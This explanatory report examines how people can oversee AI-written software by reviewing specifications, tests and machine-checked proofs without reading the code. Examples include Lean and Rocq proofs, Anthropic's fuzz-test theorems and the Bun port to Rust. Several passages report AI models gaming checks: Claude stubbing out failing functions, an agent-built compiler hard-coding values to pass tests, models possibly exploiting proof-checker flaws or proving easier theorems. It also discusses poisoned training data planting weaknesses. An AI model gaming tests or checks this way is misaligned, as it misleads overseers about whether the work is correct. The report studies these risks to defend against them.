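# Reviewing specifications and tests instead of code when AI writes software

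## What a reviewer can read instead of the code

In code review, a second programmer reads new code before it goes into use. This is one of software engineering's main safeguards, but it works only if people can read code as fast as it arrives. AI language models now write code much faster than that. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from the developers of the proof language Lean, reports that parallel AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The essay also cites Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding", as accepting every change a model proposes without reading it, though he later described a more careful routine for code that matters.

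Several proposals would change what reviewers read. *AfterVibe* (2026) proposes that they read short, readable statements of intent instead of the generated code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) treats the code as a build product that a team can regenerate at will, so reviewing the specification replaces code review as the main quality gate. In the strongest version of the idea, a person reads something short that constrains the code, a machine checks that the code conforms, and nobody reads the code. This raises the question of whether people can still oversee software this way.

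Programmers already trust code they have not read. As *The Specification Spectrum* points out, they rarely audit the thousands of lines in a third-party library when they install it, relying instead on a sparse README file, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions. A popular library has other users who run into its faults first, but newly generated code does not. Still, writing specifications for AI systems is becoming more common. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reports specification files in over 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them dating from 2025 or later.

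The *implementation* is the code that runs. A *specification* is a statement of what the code must do, written in ordinary language or in a formal language that a machine can check. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports on a September 2025 seminar where specialists disagreed about the second term. Some meant a description of a program's expected behaviour, while others counted nearly any software artefact, including code. The group gave up on a definition and instead listed useful properties, such as whether a specification is formal or readable. This report uses the narrower sense, because the aim is to give reviewers something to read other than the code.

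### A request with two meanings

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, opens with a seemingly simple request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. A typical model writes one line of Python that keeps one copy of each number, so [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4]. The code runs and looks right, but it is wrong for a user who meant "remove every number that appears more than once" and wanted [1,3,4].

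Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. It has always existed, but a human developer can close much of it by asking questions or knowing the business. A model that answers immediately picks whichever reading its training makes more likely. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, found the example in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises, where the intended answer is the second one. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, observe that the task descriptions people give to coding models are often ambiguous or incomplete.

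Reading the code would not necessarily expose the mistake. A reviewer could understand that one line perfectly and still approve it because they had the other meaning in mind. People have to compare whatever they read with an intention that exists only in someone's head, and the argument for specifications is that they make this comparison easier.

### From plain sentences to generated code

The weakest form of specification is a more detailed request in plain English. For example, "Remove every number that occurs more than once and keep the rest in their original order" makes clear which list the user wants. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives a larger example. "Add photo sharing to my app" leaves a model to choose formats, permissions and size limits, whereas the specified version allows JPEG or PNG files up to 10 MB, lets only the uploader delete a photo, and shrinks images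 to 1024 pixels. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro lead users through writing documents of this kind before any code exists. However, no program can mechanically check an implementation against a paragraph of English. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) states that AI systems can interpret natural-language descriptions, but that this ability does not provide the guarantees of formal specifications.

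A *type signature* declares the kinds of input and output a function has, and the compiler rejects code that breaks it. For this request the signature is "list of integers in, list of integers out". Both readings of the request fit, and so does a function that returns its input unchanged. Some languages allow much richer types. A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type, such as an integer that must be greater than zero. Dependent types can refer to values, so the signature of matrix multiplication can require the number of columns in the first matrix to equal the number of rows in the second. A refinement type for "list with no repeated number" would rule out returning the input unchanged here, but it would allow both [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4], because neither contains a repeat.

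A single *test* does settle the question. It runs the function on [1,2,3,2,4] and expects [1,3,4], so code that keeps one copy of each repeated number fails. The *test oracle* is whatever judges a test's output as right or wrong. Here it is the expected list, which somebody had to supply. However, a function that returns [1,3,4] for every input also passes. *Property-based tests* replace the single example with a general rule and check it on many generated inputs, but the rule has to be strong enough to reject wrong code. *The Specification Spectrum* illustrates the technique with a sorting function and checks that no element of the result is larger than the next one, a rule that a function always returning an empty list would also satisfy.

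A *precondition* defines which inputs to a function are valid, and a *postcondition* is a formal condition that the output must satisfy for every valid input. Lahiri's postcondition for the remove-all reading has two lines. The first, `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`, requires each number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. That excludes [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. The second line requires the result to include every number that occurs exactly once in the input, since an empty list would otherwise pass.

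Small omissions like this matter a good deal. Endres and colleagues show two postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for the same request, one for each reading. The one for the keep-one-copy reading only compares the number of distinct values in the input and output lists, so returning the input unchanged satisfies it, as does returning the unrelated list [7,8,9,10]. Even Lahiri's pair constrains neither the order of the result nor the number of copies in it, so [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] both pass, which may or may not be a fault depending on what the user wanted.

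Full formal specifications with proofs are further along the range. Filliâtre's *Removing duplicate elements in an array, using a mutable set* specifies the keep-one-copy reading in Why3, a program verification tool. The function takes an array with at least one element and returns an array. The postconditions are that the result has no repeats and that a value appears in the result if and only if it appears in the input. Automatic provers then proved more than twenty small conditions, such as that an index stays within the array or that a loop preserves a stated property, most of them in a few hundredths of a second. A reader who trusts the tool can skip the loops. However, the specification doesn't fix the order of the result, so [4,3,2,1] conforms as well as [1,2,3,4] does.

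A formal specification can also be based on the wrong reading of a task. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) examined a collection of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. One task was to remove all elements that have duplicates, but GPT-4 wrote a specification for keeping one copy of each. The collection includes GPT-4's output only where the verifier could prove that the code met the specification, so this program has a valid proof even though it does the wrong thing.

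The far end of the range is the *domain-specific language*, a notation for one kind of problem from which a tool generates the code. In SQL, the language of database queries, `SELECT DISTINCT` keeps one copy of each value, while grouping by value with `HAVING COUNT(*) = 1` keeps only the values that appear once. The database works out how to do either. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a language called 3D. A verified tool then turns the 3D into C or Rust code that reads network messages. 3DGen has covered 20 standard formats this way. According to Piskala, carmakers have worked similarly for years. Their engineers build control algorithms as Simulink models and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. In all these cases the specification has become the program, but each language serves only its own domain.

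### Stating and checking

Every form in this range states what code should do. Checking that the code does it is a separate task, and Lahiri distinguishes three ways to do this. The two-line postcondition can be used in all three.

A programmer can test the function by running it on chosen inputs and checking whether the postcondition holds. This takes little effort but covers only finitely many cases. The two lines can also stay in the finished program as run-time checks, which test the result of every call and stop the program before a wrong list does further damage. These checks cover the inputs that actually occur, but they slow the program and reveal a fault only when it happens. A proof covers all valid inputs, including ones nobody thought of. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025) compares a unit test to running an experiment, because code that passes under the conditions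 tried may still fail under others.

Proofs can be long and hard to follow, but people need not read them. A *proof checker* is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The Lean essay describes a checker of a few thousand lines, short enough to audit completely. The proof means what it appears to mean only if the *trusted base* is also right. This base consists of the specification, the definitions it uses, the model of the machine, and the checker itself. The specification is a particular problem because, as Lahiri argued in 2024, no algorithm can establish that it matches an informal intention, even though a machine can check code against it.

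A specification is *sound* if it rejects no correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect behaviour. For the remove-all request, a rule that the result must be in ascending order would be unsound if the user wanted the original order, because it would reject correct results. The first line of Lahiri's postcondition alone is sound but incomplete, because it accepts the empty list. A *vacuous* specification is so weak that wrong code satisfies it, and the extreme case is the postcondition `true`. The definitions of sound and complete used here are Lahiri's, but some researchers swap the two terms. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, calls a specification sound if only correct programs satisfy it. Both properties depend on what the user wants, so researchers who try to measure them use stand-ins such as tests.

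### The comparison with compilers

Those who expect people to stop reading code often point to compilers, which translate programs into machine code that almost nobody inspects. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), which forecasts that AI will make formal verification mainstream, makes this comparison for code that comes with a proof. Others apply it to language models in general. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes the language model as the ultimate compiler front-end, turning a description directly into a program.

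The usual objection to comparing models with compilers is that compilers are deterministic and models are not. *Worth Reading* (2026), a networking engineer's blog post, raises this objection and adds that decades of bug-fixing have left compilers nearly free of errors. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, argues at length that the same prompt can yield different code on each run, while a compiler preserves the meaning of its input. But determinism matters less than the ambiguity of the request. A model that always answered "remove duplicates" with code that keeps one copy of each item would be repeatable, but the code would still be wrong for users who meant something else.

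Trail of Bits' own test case supports the same conclusion. The company asked three leading models for a Python translation of a C function that adds one to an integer. All three gave the same answer, and none addressed the fact that C leaves the result undefined when the number grows too large for its storage, while Python integers keep growing. This is weak evidence of mistranslation, because the C standard permits any behaviour at that point, which makes the Python version a legitimate translation. It would be wrong only if the original programmer had relied on what one particular compiler did, and the C code doesn't record whether they did.

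The comparison with a compiler is weak because the inputs differ. A compiler receives a complete program, and its remaining choices, such as how to use registers or lay out memory, do not change the results the language defines. A model has to fill gaps in the request it receives, and how it fills some of them affects the program's results.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, try to repair the comparison by outlawing the gaps. In their language a person writes only constraints, a model supplies the code and the proofs, and the Dafny verifier checks everything. The model must also prove that the specification allows just one answer. If *pre(x)* means that *x* is a valid input and *q(x, o)* means that output *o* satisfies the specification for *x*, the obligation is

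*pre(x)* and *q(x, o₁)* and *q(x, o₂)* together imply *o₁ = o₂*, for every *x*, *o₁* and *o₂*.

A second obligation is that every valid input must have at least one acceptable output, which catches contradictory specifications. A specification for the maximum of a list meets both obligations with two constraints, that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. Lahiri's postcondition would fail the first obligation because [1,3,4] and [4,3,1] both satisfy the postcondition. Its author would have to specify the order and the number of copies before getting any code.

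With that rule in place, regenerating the program cannot change its outputs, which makes the comparison to a compiler a good one. The rule also gives the writer less freedom to leave details open. The model still determines the program's speed, and Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that code could be deliberately slow on certain inputs. The intent gap also remains, since an unambiguous specification can still be based on a misreading of what the user wants.

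### Three views

The first view is that people should read formal specifications, while a model writes both the code and the proof and a small checker verifies the proof. *Provably Safe AI* calls this "vericoding". The second is that good tests and observed behaviour are enough for most software. Some developers in *The Specification Spectrum* take roughly this position, expecting to supply the tests and let the model supply the code. The third is that people must still read code. Trail of Bits advises reading all of it for now, while *I still care about the code* sets the minimum at reading the test code.

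## The case for formal specifications with machine-checked proofs

Computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, Lean creator Leonardo de Moura, and MIT physicist Max Tegmark argue that once a person has approved the specification and a checker has accepted the proof, nobody needs to read the proof or the code. Kleppmann would rather have code produced this way than handwritten code.

Tools for machine-checked proofs have existed for decades, but the cost of using them has kept most programmers away. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs instead of the developer. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years, and he guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Models that write proofs make the method cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal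 software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) points out that bugs are also becoming more expensive, because AI can now find and exploit them easily.

When Kleppmann made his forecast in December 2025, a specialist still had to guide the models, and he thought full automation might take a few more years. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude had written a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days of largely autonomous work. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) concludes that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but has reservations about what people take "formal verification" to mean.

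### What a person reads at each step

The specification comes first, and it is the only part that a person has to read closely. If the request is to remove every number that occurs more than once, the specification would contain Lahiri's two-line postcondition and, if the user cares about order, a third line that specifies the order. The reader also has to check the definitions those lines use. For example, if `count` ignored negative numbers, the two lines would look right but mean something else.

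In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, which avoids the need for logical notation. The user and the model write this program together, then the model writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same output. For the remove-all request, the slow program could compare every number with every other, which takes about 100 million comparisons for a list of 10,000. The fast version would keep a tally instead. A person has to read only the slow program. Because that program returns one specific list, it also determines the order and the number of copies, which Lahiri's postcondition left open.

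Sequent, a London startup, lets engineers start with a rule in plain language, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*). An AI system then searches for a proof, and HOL4, a separate checker that uses no AI, accepts or rejects it. HOL4 can only check formal statements, so somebody still has to make sure that the formal rule matches the English one. Kleppmann accepts that models may lose subtleties when they translate between the two, but considers the risk manageable.

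Next the model writes the code and the proof, and the person reads neither. In Lean, the model can build a proof one step at a time, and after each step Lean displays what remains to be proved and which facts are available. De Moura prefers this to verifiers that pass the whole problem to an automatic solver, because a bare pass or fail doesn't show the model how to proceed. An update to the solver can also break a proof that used to pass. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes similar trouble with F*, a language that relies on such a solver. Simple cases work, but users can easily write something that keeps the solver running for hours.

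Finally, the person reads the checker's verdict. They also need to know that the accepted theorem is the one they approved, since an AI could submit a valid proof of something easier. A Lean tool called comparator checks that the two theorems match, and Keles reports that it is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. Axiom, a company that verifies software in Lean, trusts both comparator and Lean's proof checker. It has people review the specification and the model of the program that its tools extract from the source code. If the extraction went wrong, a valid proof would describe a different program.

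When the code changes, the model has to produce a new proof, but the person has nothing new to read unless the specification has changed too. This matters to Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange and Sequent's first paying customer. Dina reports that Sequent's tool has proved an upper limit on what any user can take from depositors in one type of Curve pool, through any possible sequence of actions. Curve's chief executive says the company can prove the same limit again whenever the code changes.

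### Why nobody has to trust the proof's author

A proof checker accepts a step only if the step applies a fixed rule correctly. Unlike a code reviewer who trusts a colleague's explanation, it does not rely on the author's competence or honesty.

Suppose the model's code for the remove-all request keeps a number only if it occurs exactly once in the input. The first line of Lahiri's postcondition then has a short proof. By a general theorem, everything that passes through a filter meets the filter's condition, which here is exactly what that line requires. Now suppose the model wrote the keep-one-copy version instead. Given [1,2,3,2,4], that code returns a list containing 2, so the proof would have to show that 2 occurs exactly once in the input, when it actually occurs twice. Valid steps cannot prove a false statement, so the model cannot produce an acceptable proof, however many times it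 tries and whether or not it is trustworthy.

For this reason, Kleppmann considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. A model may also fail to prove something true about correct code, which wastes time but doesn't let a bug through. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares searching for a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. He says 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof.

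De Moura extends the argument to deliberate sabotage. Someone who poisoned a model's training data could plant subtle weaknesses in every program the model writes, and an attacker who knew the test suite could choose bugs that the tests miss. Code can be fitted to its tests even without an attacker. De Moura reports that the C compiler written by Anthropic's agents contains hard-coded values that pass its tests but would not work more generally. A proof that covers every input would rule out code that works only on the tests.

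De Moura concludes that a proof "cannot be gamed". That is true of the inputs, since a proof covers all of them, but the specification still determines which properties are proved. His example is an encryption library that passes every test but whose running time varies slightly with the secret key, so an attacker can work out the key by timing it. Trying to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would expose the flaw, but only if the specification included timing and the model of the machine represented it.

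The checker could also contain a bug. Keles notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model might have exploited a flaw in the checker. De Moura's answer is to have several teams independently write checkers in different languages, so that a false proof would have to get past every checker. He also argues that the company selling the AI should not control the checker.

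Langley agrees that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, but he adds two practical exceptions. Badly organised proofs take a lot of work to repair when the code changes, and very complicated ones can make the checker run out of memory. Neither problem would make an accepted proof wrong. He expects models to reduce the first problem, and in his own limited tests they avoided the second.

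### Tegmark's larger proposal

Tegmark wants to go beyond replacing code review. He proposes that people use their most powerful neural networks to discover new algorithms and write them out as verified software, then deploy that software instead of the networks. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method down as code and then verify the code, rather than put him at the controls.

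The proposal depends on a conjecture that more intelligent systems can turn a larger share of what they know into code. Tegmark supports it by comparing cats, which cannot write down any of their knowledge this way, with people, who can write down a modest fraction of theirs. The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't based on measurements.

The proposal also needs a formal specification for each algorithm. A formal specification can require a rocket to arrive within certain limits of speed and position, but it is much harder to specify what makes a good translation of a novel. Keles makes a similar distinction within ordinary software, comparing a database to a car's engine, whose correct behaviour people can define, and a user interface to the car's seat, which depends partly on taste.

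### A theorem about a compression library

De Moura's main example is zlib, a compression library found in countless programs. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then proved several theorems about that version. The main one is

*decompress(compress(d, l)) = d*, for all data *d* smaller than 1 GB and every compression level *l*.

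The theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original, which a reader can understand without knowing how compression works. But it does not require the compressed data to be smaller, or other programs to be able to read it. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The evidence that the Lean version is compatible with zlib comes from tests, so this example depends on both proof and testing. The proof also assumes that the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the runtime, found by fuzzing a verified zlib.

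Claude added the size limit to make the proof easier to finish, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The limit is harmless to a reader who notices it, but it restricts anyone building on the result. De Moura argues that verified components fit together safely because the proof for one can use the theorems proved about another. A verified backup program could use the zlib theorem for files under 1 GB, but would need a new proof for larger files.

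### From fuzz tests to theorems

Writing a specification for every library would be slow. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published a study that mostly avoided this by starting from existing tests, the *fuzz tests* that Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs on open-source libraries. In a fuzz test, a small program feeds a library large amounts of generated data and checks for crashes. Claude proved no-crash theorems for 239 of these programs, in 123 libraries.

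Fuzz tests are easy to turn into theorems because their test oracle is the same for every input. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the program has to exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is, for example, reading past the end of an array, and an assertion is a check that a programmer has written into the code. A fuzz test applies this rule to as many inputs as time allows, while the theorem applies it to all of them:

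For every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, running the compiled program on *x* ends in a normal exit.

The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so random testing can try only a tiny share of them. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and Rocq's checker compared each one with the stated property. The project took a few weeks, and Keles puts the total length of the proofs at a billion lines. A reviewer can skip the proofs and read the general rule, the model of the machine and the small test program that determines which library functions run.

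Anthropic reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. Attempting a proof often exposes bugs. To prove that a program never reads past the end of an array, the model has to account for every place where the program reads from one, and it gets stuck wherever the claim is false. Claude patched the bugs it found, so in those cases the proof applies to the patched code, not to the version people were already using.

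In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a similar benefit from a much smaller effort. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it does not prove the code is correct. Because the model did both the formalising and the proving, a person would still have to check that it had chosen the right properties and assumptions.

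Anthropic's theorems apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and linked with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a simplified model of Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger version of the C library. The proofs are still good evidence about the C source code, which is mostly the same everywhere, but they do not guarantee anything about the compiled programs on most people's computers.

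The property is also modest, since a library for reading JSON, a common data format, could return an empty result for every file and never crash. But many serious security holes come from crashes and memory errors, and no test suite can rule those out for every input up to 64 MB.

### Proofs about machine code

Anthropic and Theorem proved theorems about compiled programs instead of source code because compilers have bugs too. In 2021 Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Dina reports that attackers used the flaw in July 2023 to take more than $60 million from older Curve pools and other projects. A proof about the pools' source code would not have prevented the theft if it assumed that the compiler was correct.

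A proof about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles notes that the same model of the processor also works for every programming language. Compiled code is much longer than source code and harder to reason about, but this matters less when an AI model writes the proofs.

In September 2026 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began applying the method to x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why x86 is harder to verify than RISC-V. On x86 with glibc, even a simple C program runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own code as it would on RISC-V with musl. One start-up function, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions on RISC-V with musl, but the version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has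 316, including 45 jumps.

The team built a model of x86 Linux programs in Lean and proved a security property of a complete program that uses glibc, from launch to exit. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind. They proved that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what the program can output if it does. The proof assumes the exact processor in the team's test machine, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. This research preview covers far less software than Anthropic's study, but it suggests that RISC-V was chosen for convenience and that the method can work on ordinary computers.

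Google DeepMind went further, proving security properties much richer than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied a team of AI agents to libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. People guided one agent as it wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision, and Lean's checker compared their results with the approved specification. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read past messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

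Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the program that DeepMind verified handles one-to-one sessions and messages but leaves out the rest of libsignal. The result is impressive, but it does not amount to a verified app. A year earlier, Tegmark had said that his own group was working on Signal and would make it the first formally verified messaging app.

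Leip argues that the trusted parts are manageable because people can check the processor model once and reuse it for every program. Each new program then needs only its own specification, which is far shorter than the proof. Keles is less comfortable with this because the models of the processor and of Linux are large and also need validation. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". By that standard, Anthropic has verified that certain entry points do not crash, and DeepMind has verified certain secrecy and authentication properties of one-to-one messaging.

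### Proving the generator once

All of these projects need a new proof for each program. Another approach is to prove that a translation tool is correct, so that everything it produces is also correct. 3DGen, which produces code from internet standards, uses a verified tool to turn each 3D description into C or Rust. Nobody has to find a proof for each new format, and the model doesn't write the final code. A person only has to compare the 3D description with the standard.

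A verified compiler applies the same idea to general programs. Ramana Kumar, Sequent's chief technology officer, helped create CakeML, a compiler with a proof of correctness down to the machine code. A theorem about a CakeML program's source code therefore also holds for the compiled version, so nobody has to reason about the machine code itself.

3D and CakeML are less flexible than Anthropic's method. 3D can only describe message formats, and CakeML only helps people who write in its language. Anthropic's method works on existing C libraries, which is why it needed such long proofs.

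### How often models succeed

In the best available measurements, from 2025, Tegmark's group found that models wrote verified code from a given specification for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark also reported that the success rate on an easier task, proving that existing code meets its specification, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

That rise comes partly from how the group counted. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that reviews the same results, explains that 68% was the best success rate in the original study, while 96% is the share of tasks that at least one of several newer models solved. The best single model reached 89%. The thesis also notes that in the test, DafnyBench, the model has to restore hints that were removed from a finished program. This is much easier than writing a program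 and its proof from scratch.

The detailed results in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) show how much depends on the language and the model:

| Task | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring proof hints in Dafny (782 tasks) | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Writing verified code in Lean (4,006 tasks) | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Writing verified code in Dafny, smaller experiment | 76.4% | 87.3% |
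| The same, with an added plain-English description | 72.0% | 86.6% |
| Writing verified Rust, smaller experiment | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| The same, with an added plain-English description | 25.6% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the 4,006 Lean tasks, and the next best model solved 12.7%. Adding a plain-English description of the task did not improve the results, which suggests that the models struggled mainly with writing the code and proof, not with understanding the specification.

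The right-hand column is more useful to someone who wants verified code. They can give the same specification to several models and keep any answer the checker accepts, because a wrong answer from one model does no harm. With ordinary code, they would have to work out which answer was right.

Success rates are also lowest in Lean, where the checking is most trustworthy. Lean requires the model to supply a full proof, which a small checker verifies. Dafny relies on a large automatic solver to do much of the proving, but that solver must then be trusted too. This difference explains only part of the gap in success rates, because the mix of tasks also differs between the languages.

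These figures are badly out of date. The models in the benchmark are more than a year old, and a model that can write 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem would presumably do far better on short programming exercises. But the newer evidence comes from individual projects, which show what models can achieve without measuring how often they fail. Anthropic's study did include some failures, and EconoTimes reports that the company is publishing specifications for the targets it could not prove alongside its proofs.

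## The case for tests and observed behaviour

Most programs have no formal specification, but many already have tests. On the second view, the test suite defines what the code must do. If new code passes a strong suite and then behaves well in use, people can accept it without a proof and without reading every line. In the blog post *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, the programmer choutos (2026) argues that a team needs enough evidence that the code is correct, and that reading it is only one way to get that evidence.

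Tests take less work than proofs, and they run the real program on a real machine, so nobody has to trust a model of the processor. Running a program on a million inputs is easy, but testing also requires a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether each output is right.

### Four ways to get a test oracle

In an *example test*, the oracle is an answer a person worked out in advance, such as [1,3,4] for the remove-all request. Anyone can read such a test and agree with it, but people tend to forget the same cases in the tests as in the code. *The Specification Spectrum* extends this point to AI-written code, where the tests pass but the program stays broken if neither the developer nor the model thinks of an empty list.

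In a *property-based test*, the oracle is a general rule. The programmer also describes the valid inputs, and a library such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates hundreds of them, favouring awkward ones such as zero and very large numbers. Here the rule could be Lahiri's two-line postcondition. Code that keeps one copy of each number would fail as soon as the library generated a list with a repeat, so nobody would have to think of the input [1,2,3,2,4]. Some useful rules don't describe the right answer. For example, saving data as JSON and reading it back should return the original data. Like the zlib theorem, this rule is easy to state but leaves much of the code's behaviour unspecified.

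*Comparison testing*, which programmers usually call differential testing, uses another program as the oracle. The tester runs the new program and an older or rival one on the same inputs and looks for differences. This works for any input that both programs accept, and nobody has to write down expected results. The new program may have copied the old one's mistakes, so choutos goes too far in saying that new code is almost certainly correct wherever the two agree. When they disagree, somebody still has to work out which is wrong.

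*Held-out scenarios* describe what a user should be able to do, and are kept where the model writing the code cannot see or change them. A person or another model judges whether the program did what each scenario required. This helps catch code that passes the visible tests but does little else, like the hard-coded values de Moura found in the C compiler. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some of their data to check that a model has learned more than its training examples.

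### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The largest well-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. His team kept fixing crashes and leaks caused by code that released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes.

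*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released.

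Bun's developers had already written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against either version. On Linux the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted none of them, and he confirmed by hand that they were really running.

Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, following a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Two more instances looked for faults in each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and Claude began removing them by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Two days after the first full run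 on the team's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. He merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Bun's Zig code, for instance, an instruction inside an assertion always runs, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of the version users receive. One such assertion contained a step that live reloading needed, so the feature worked in the debugging version but broke for some users. In another case, Claude left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

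Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, an outside company that runs other companies' applications, confirmed one of the improvements by running the same script on both versions. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds with the Zig version, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds with the Rust version.

Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August 2026. The September notes for Bun 1.4.1 list 15 regressions in 1.4.0 but not their causes. One caused network requests with a timeout of four seconds or less to end too early. Version 1.4 also added many features, so the port may have caused only some of the regressions. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a May report of a flaw that ordinary tests could easily miss. A function that the Rust code presented as safe could leave behind a reference to memory that was no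 longer valid, but only when other code used the function in particular ways.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, doubts that the tests were good enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should catch everything in a million lines of new code. The suite didn't catch everything, as the 19 regressions show. But the port had other safeguards. Rust's compiler catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, and Sumner read much of the new code alongside the old. Because he did, Bun is weaker evidence that tests can replace review.

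### A compiler checked against GCC

Unlike Sumner's agents, which had a working program to translate, the agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler started from scratch. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in Rust. They had no internet access, and each agent chose its own next task.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He found existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes. He warns that the checks have to be nearly perfect, or the model will solve the wrong problem.

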